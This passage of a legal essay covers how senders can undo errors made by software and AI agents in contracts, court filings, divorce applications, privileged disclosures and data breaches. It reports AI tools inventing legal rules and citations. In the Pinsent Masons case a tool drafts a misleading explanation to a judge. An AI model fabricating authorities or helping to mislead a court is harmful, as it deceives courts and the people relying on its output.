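If the recipient is also software, it isn't clear whose knowledge of the mistake counts. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. B2C2's program had a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for when it had too little market data. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and Quoine's software forced some customers to buy ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and a majority of the court held it liable for doing so (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

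Neither side's staff knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the software made the contracts. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He had set the fallback price as a precaution, so the defence failed. The judges also refused to imagine a last-minute meeting at which both sides saw the price and reconsidered, because the parties had chosen to trade in a way that gave them no such chance.

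*Quoine* therefore mainly protects the other party. The user of a faulty agent can escape the contract only by showing that somebody behind the other system knew about this kind of mistake and meant to profit from it. That would probably include a debtor who instructs his own agent to accept any settlement offer that seems to have a misplaced decimal point. An English court isn't bound by the decision, but it might well start with a similar approach. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), the English High Court found that insurers could be bound by policies that their brokers' software had issued before the insurers knew about them.

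The test is harder to apply to a language model. The Singapore court relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could work backwards from the trade to the programmer's intentions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers non-deterministic systems that run without a human in the loop. Nobody at the company that developed the model decided what to offer J. Patel. The person who wrote the agent's instructions is a better candidate for the programmer's role in the test, and the court's reference to "the person running the algorithm" allows that reading, but no case seems to have settled the point.

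Every US state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent. A business therefore can't escape a deal merely because nobody read it.

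Section 10 gives relief for some errors, mostly to the person dealing with a firm's agent rather than to the firm. Suppose an American customer offers to pay $2,500 a month when he means $250, and the agent accepts immediately without letting him check or correct the figure. He can avoid the agreement if he tells the firm promptly after discovering the error, takes reasonable steps to return anything he received and hasn't benefited from it. He would not have this right if the agent had shown him the figure and asked him to confirm it. When the firm's own agent types the wrong number, the firm has no matching right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure that would have caught the error, and the firm followed it but the customer didn't.

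The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it, and neither England nor the United States appears to have done so. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

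That gives the agent's user more protection than *Quoine*, because it doesn't require a plan to exploit the mistake and it covers unexpected actions that aren't mistakes about a term. But the user has to show that he couldn't reasonably have expected the action, which will become harder as more businesses learn that language models misread dates and invent facts.

### Documents filed with a court

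A claimant in England can amend a claim freely until it is served on the defendant. After that, the claimant needs the other parties' written consent or the court's permission. The court often serves a claim itself soon after issuing it, so the free period may be short. If an AI agent has filed the same claim twice, the claimant can discontinue one by notice. This usually means paying the defendant's costs, except on the small claims track, but the claimant may still lose the court fee.

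A court can also set aside a mistaken default judgment. It must do so if Patel had paid the whole claim before it entered judgment. It may also do so if he has a real prospect of defending the claim, and it considers whether he applied promptly. Until the judgment is set aside, it can appear on a public register that lenders check, and setting it aside won't restore a mortgage offer he lost in the meantime.

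In American federal courts, Rule 11 gives a lawyer a limited opportunity to withdraw a bad filing. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the lawyer with the motion, then wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or properly corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A lawyer who discovers an invented case before the opponent serves a motion has no reason to wait for one.

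The 21-day period also doesn't apply to the judge, who can order a lawyer to explain herself without first letting her withdraw the paper. In *In re Richburg*, a South Carolina bankruptcy case described by the National Law Review, the parties had resolved their dispute, but the court noticed the invented citations and held a hearing anyway. The court imposed no fine and ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI ethics.

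*In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, a bankruptcy case in Alabama, turned out much worse. A lawyer at one of the largest American firms filed motions with fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases. The court pointed out that her authorities didn't support her argument and ruled against her. Her motion to reconsider contained more invented citations. She withdrew it at the hearing, but the court still revoked her permission to appear in the case, and her firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the court ordered a New York lawyer to explain false citations, and his response contained more of them. The court entered default judgment against his client.

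A lawyer who withdraws a paper may still have to correct what she told the court. Under the ABA's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must correct a false statement of material fact or law she made to a tribunal, even if this means revealing confidential information. In England, solicitors must not mislead the court by act or omission. *Ayinde*, the 2025 judgment on fabricated citations, lists factors that affect how severely a court responds, including whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

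### A correction that misled the judge again

Pinsent Masons, the law firm that reported itself to the SRA, had an opportunity to give that kind of explanation, but sent something else, which Mullen (2026) describes in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. The firm had asked the High Court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else and release him from liability. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to grant the release for liquidations. A junior solicitor asked the firm's AI tool, which produced the text of a rule giving the court that power. The real rule sets out who may apply for a transfer.

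Before the letter went out, the tool repeatedly warned the solicitor, whom the judgment calls only "Lawyer A", to check the wording on the government's legislation website. A partner who didn't know that AI was involved called the draft "good to go", and a senior associate gave it a cursory look because it had already been checked. Lawyer A asked the tool about the wording again, removed the quotation marks and sent the letter on 30 March.

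Mullen looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the tool, which drafted a reply admitting that the quoted words didn't exist. Lawyer A then asked for a version that explained why the first letter had mentioned the rule. The senior associate assumed that some research lay behind that letter, and suggested calling the quotation a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A copied her message into the tool, which filled in X, Y and Z. The tool also listed points to check before sending, including whether the account matched how the firm had actually written the first letter. The account didn't match, but the reply still went to the court.

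The judge found the explanation "impossible to accept" and ordered the lawyers to give evidence. He accepted that the partner and senior associate hadn't meant to mislead him. He had serious doubts about Lawyer A, who hadn't given evidence, but decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate and left the investigation to the SRA. The firm agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen wrote that he might have required only payment of the costs if the firm had admitted the real cause and apologised after the first letter.

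A sending agent could repeat this sequence with fewer people involved, because it would answer the judge's email using the same model that made up the rule. To correct an error, a person needs to find out what happened before anyone drafts the explanation. At Pinsent Masons, the evidence was available in 59 pages of chat records, but the senior associate apparently didn't ask to see them until it was too late.

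### A divorce for the wrong couple

Sending a legal document can produce a court order that even an immediate, honest admission of a mistake can't undo. The clearest example is *Williams v Williams* (McFarlane, 2024), which didn't involve AI.

Mr and Mrs Williams separated in January 2023. Mrs Williams applied for a divorce, and in August the court made a conditional order, the stage before the final one. They were still arguing about money on 3 October, when someone at her solicitors, Vardags, meant to apply for another client's final order on the courts' online portal but opened the Williams file by mistake. The application went in at 5.14pm, and the system granted the divorce at 5.35pm.

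McFarlane, the head of the Family Division, corrected Mrs Williams's barrister for describing this as clicking the wrong button. After choosing the wrong case, the user had gone through several more screens that prominently displayed the couple's names, including a confirmation screen. A sending agent that opens the wrong matter could pass the same screens in seconds, unless separate software compares the names with the client's instructions.

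Vardags discovered the error two days later and applied on 6 October to set the divorce aside. But the firm didn't give the husband formal notice, because it thought the court could deal with the matter administratively. He found out on 11 October and asked for a hearing. Six days later, a deputy district judge purported to cancel the divorce without a hearing, in an order with words missing. The wife's solicitors found the order on the portal in November and told the husband he was still married, but he disagreed. For months he didn't know whether he was married, and he worried about the effect on his will and his tax.

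McFarlane first set aside the deputy judge's order because the husband had been entitled to a hearing. He then considered how the wife might undo the divorce. The "slip rule" lets a court correct an accidental error in its order, but this order was what the court had intended, and the error was in the application. The court also has general powers to vary its orders, but McFarlane held that these didn't override the established law on final divorces. That law protects certainty because either spouse may remarry and everyone else is entitled to rely on the order.

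The wife argued that the order was invalid because she had never consented to the application. The judge answered that her solicitors had general authority to act for her, so the court was entitled to accept the application. No earlier case had set aside a final divorce when the procedure was completely regular, and he refused to do so here. He would have left the order in place even if he had had the power to set it aside. The husband's barrister suggested that her remedy, if any, was to sue her solicitors for negligence.

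The decision still appears to be good law. Later in 2024, in *Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*, the same judge considered divorces that people had started a day too early because an error in the online system let them. He left those in place too, although the procedure in that case was irregular.

Courts treat some orders less strictly than a divorce. English courts regularly set aside default judgments, and American federal courts can relieve a party from a final judgment because of a mistake if the party applies within a reasonable time and no later than a year after the judgment. In *Waetzig v. Halliburton* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that this power extends to a case the claimant voluntarily dropped. An American firm whose agent withdraws the wrong claim can therefore ask a federal court to reopen the case, but the court can refuse.

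### Privileged and personal information

When an agent sends confidential legal advice to the other side, the first aim is to stop the recipient from using it. In American federal litigation, Evidence Rule 502(b) preserves privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A firm that lets an agent send documents unread could struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. Its opponent would ask what checks it had in place, and might argue that without review it had no meaningful ones.

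Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can order in advance that disclosures connected with the case don't waive privilege, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. Depending on the order's wording, the firm may not have to prove that it was careful. A private agreement between the parties binds only them, so a firm that uses agents in federal litigation should ask for an order at the start. Neither part of the rule helps with an email about an invoice that isn't part of a court case.

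Once a sender notifies the other side that it claims a document is privileged, federal procedure requires the recipient to return, destroy or set aside the document, and not to use it until the court resolves the dispute. Under the ABA's Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document and knows or should know that it was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to return the document, and it doesn't apply to a customer without a lawyer.

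In England, a party who inspects a privileged document that the other side disclosed by accident may use it only with the court's permission. As with a mistaken offer, the outcome often depends on whether the recipient realised there was a mistake. The Court of Appeal held in *Al Fayed v Commissioner of Police* (2002) that it is usually too late to object once the other side has inspected the document, unless the mistake was obvious. In *Atlantisrealm v Intelligent Land Investments* (2017), one solicitor missed the error but a colleague noticed it before the firm had used the email, and the court ordered its return. These rules are part of formal disclosure, which doesn't apply in the same way to small claims. If the plumber's agent sends his legal advice to Patel, the plumber may instead have to seek an injunction for breach of confidence, which would cost far more than the £2,000 debt.

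A successful clawback restores privilege, but the recipient still knows what the document said. If it shows that the plumber would settle for £1,500, a court can stop Patel's solicitor from quoting it, but it would be hard to prove that the figure influenced her next offer. An American court can disqualify a lawyer who has learned too much, though it will hesitate to take away someone's choice of lawyer because of an opponent's mistake. If the recipient also uses an AI agent, the advice may already be in the agent's notes and search index, so the firm's clawback letter should ask the recipient to delete summaries as well as the original.

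Personal data breaches have a separate deadline. Under UK data protection law, an organisation that controls the data must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, but it must keep a record. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Weekends count, so a firm that learns on Friday at 5pm that its agent has emailed a customer's medical records to a stranger has until Monday at 5pm. A software supplier that only processes the data reports to the firm, so their agreement should require the supplier to report problems immediately.

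The United States has no single equivalent. Every state has its own breach notification law, and many cover only certain kinds of information, such as Social Security or bank account numbers. The same misdirected letter may require notice to customers in one state and not in another. Notification gives people a chance to protect themselves, for example by changing an account number, but it doesn't undo the disclosure.

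### What the sender can still do

| Document | What is possible | Time limit | What only compensation can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reminder or letter before action, England | Withdraw by notice | None fixed | Worry and wasted time |
| Ordinary offer, England | Withdraw | Before acceptance | Nothing, though the other side has learned the price |
| Part 36 offer, England | Withdraw after the period for acceptance, or earlier with permission if the other side has accepted | Usually 21 days; apply within seven days of acceptance | A settlement that the sender regrets |
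| Accepted offer with a mistaken term | Treat as void if the other side knew | Object immediately | The full loss, if the other side didn't know |
| Claim form, England | Amend or discontinue | Amend freely until service, then with consent or permission | Court fee and the defendant's time |
| Default judgment, England | Have it set aside | Promptly | Harm from a damaged credit record |
| US federal pleading or motion | Withdraw or correct | 21 days after service of a sanctions motion | The other side's costs |
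| False statement to a court | Correct, with the true explanation | Immediately | Wasted costs |
| Final divorce order after regular procedure, England | Compensate only | None | Lost financial or tax benefits |
| Privileged document in litigation | Claw back, if the court's conditions are met | Promptly | Use of what the reader remembers |
| Personal data, UK | Notify, and ask the recipient to delete it | 72 hours to tell the regulator, where feasible | Distress and financial loss |
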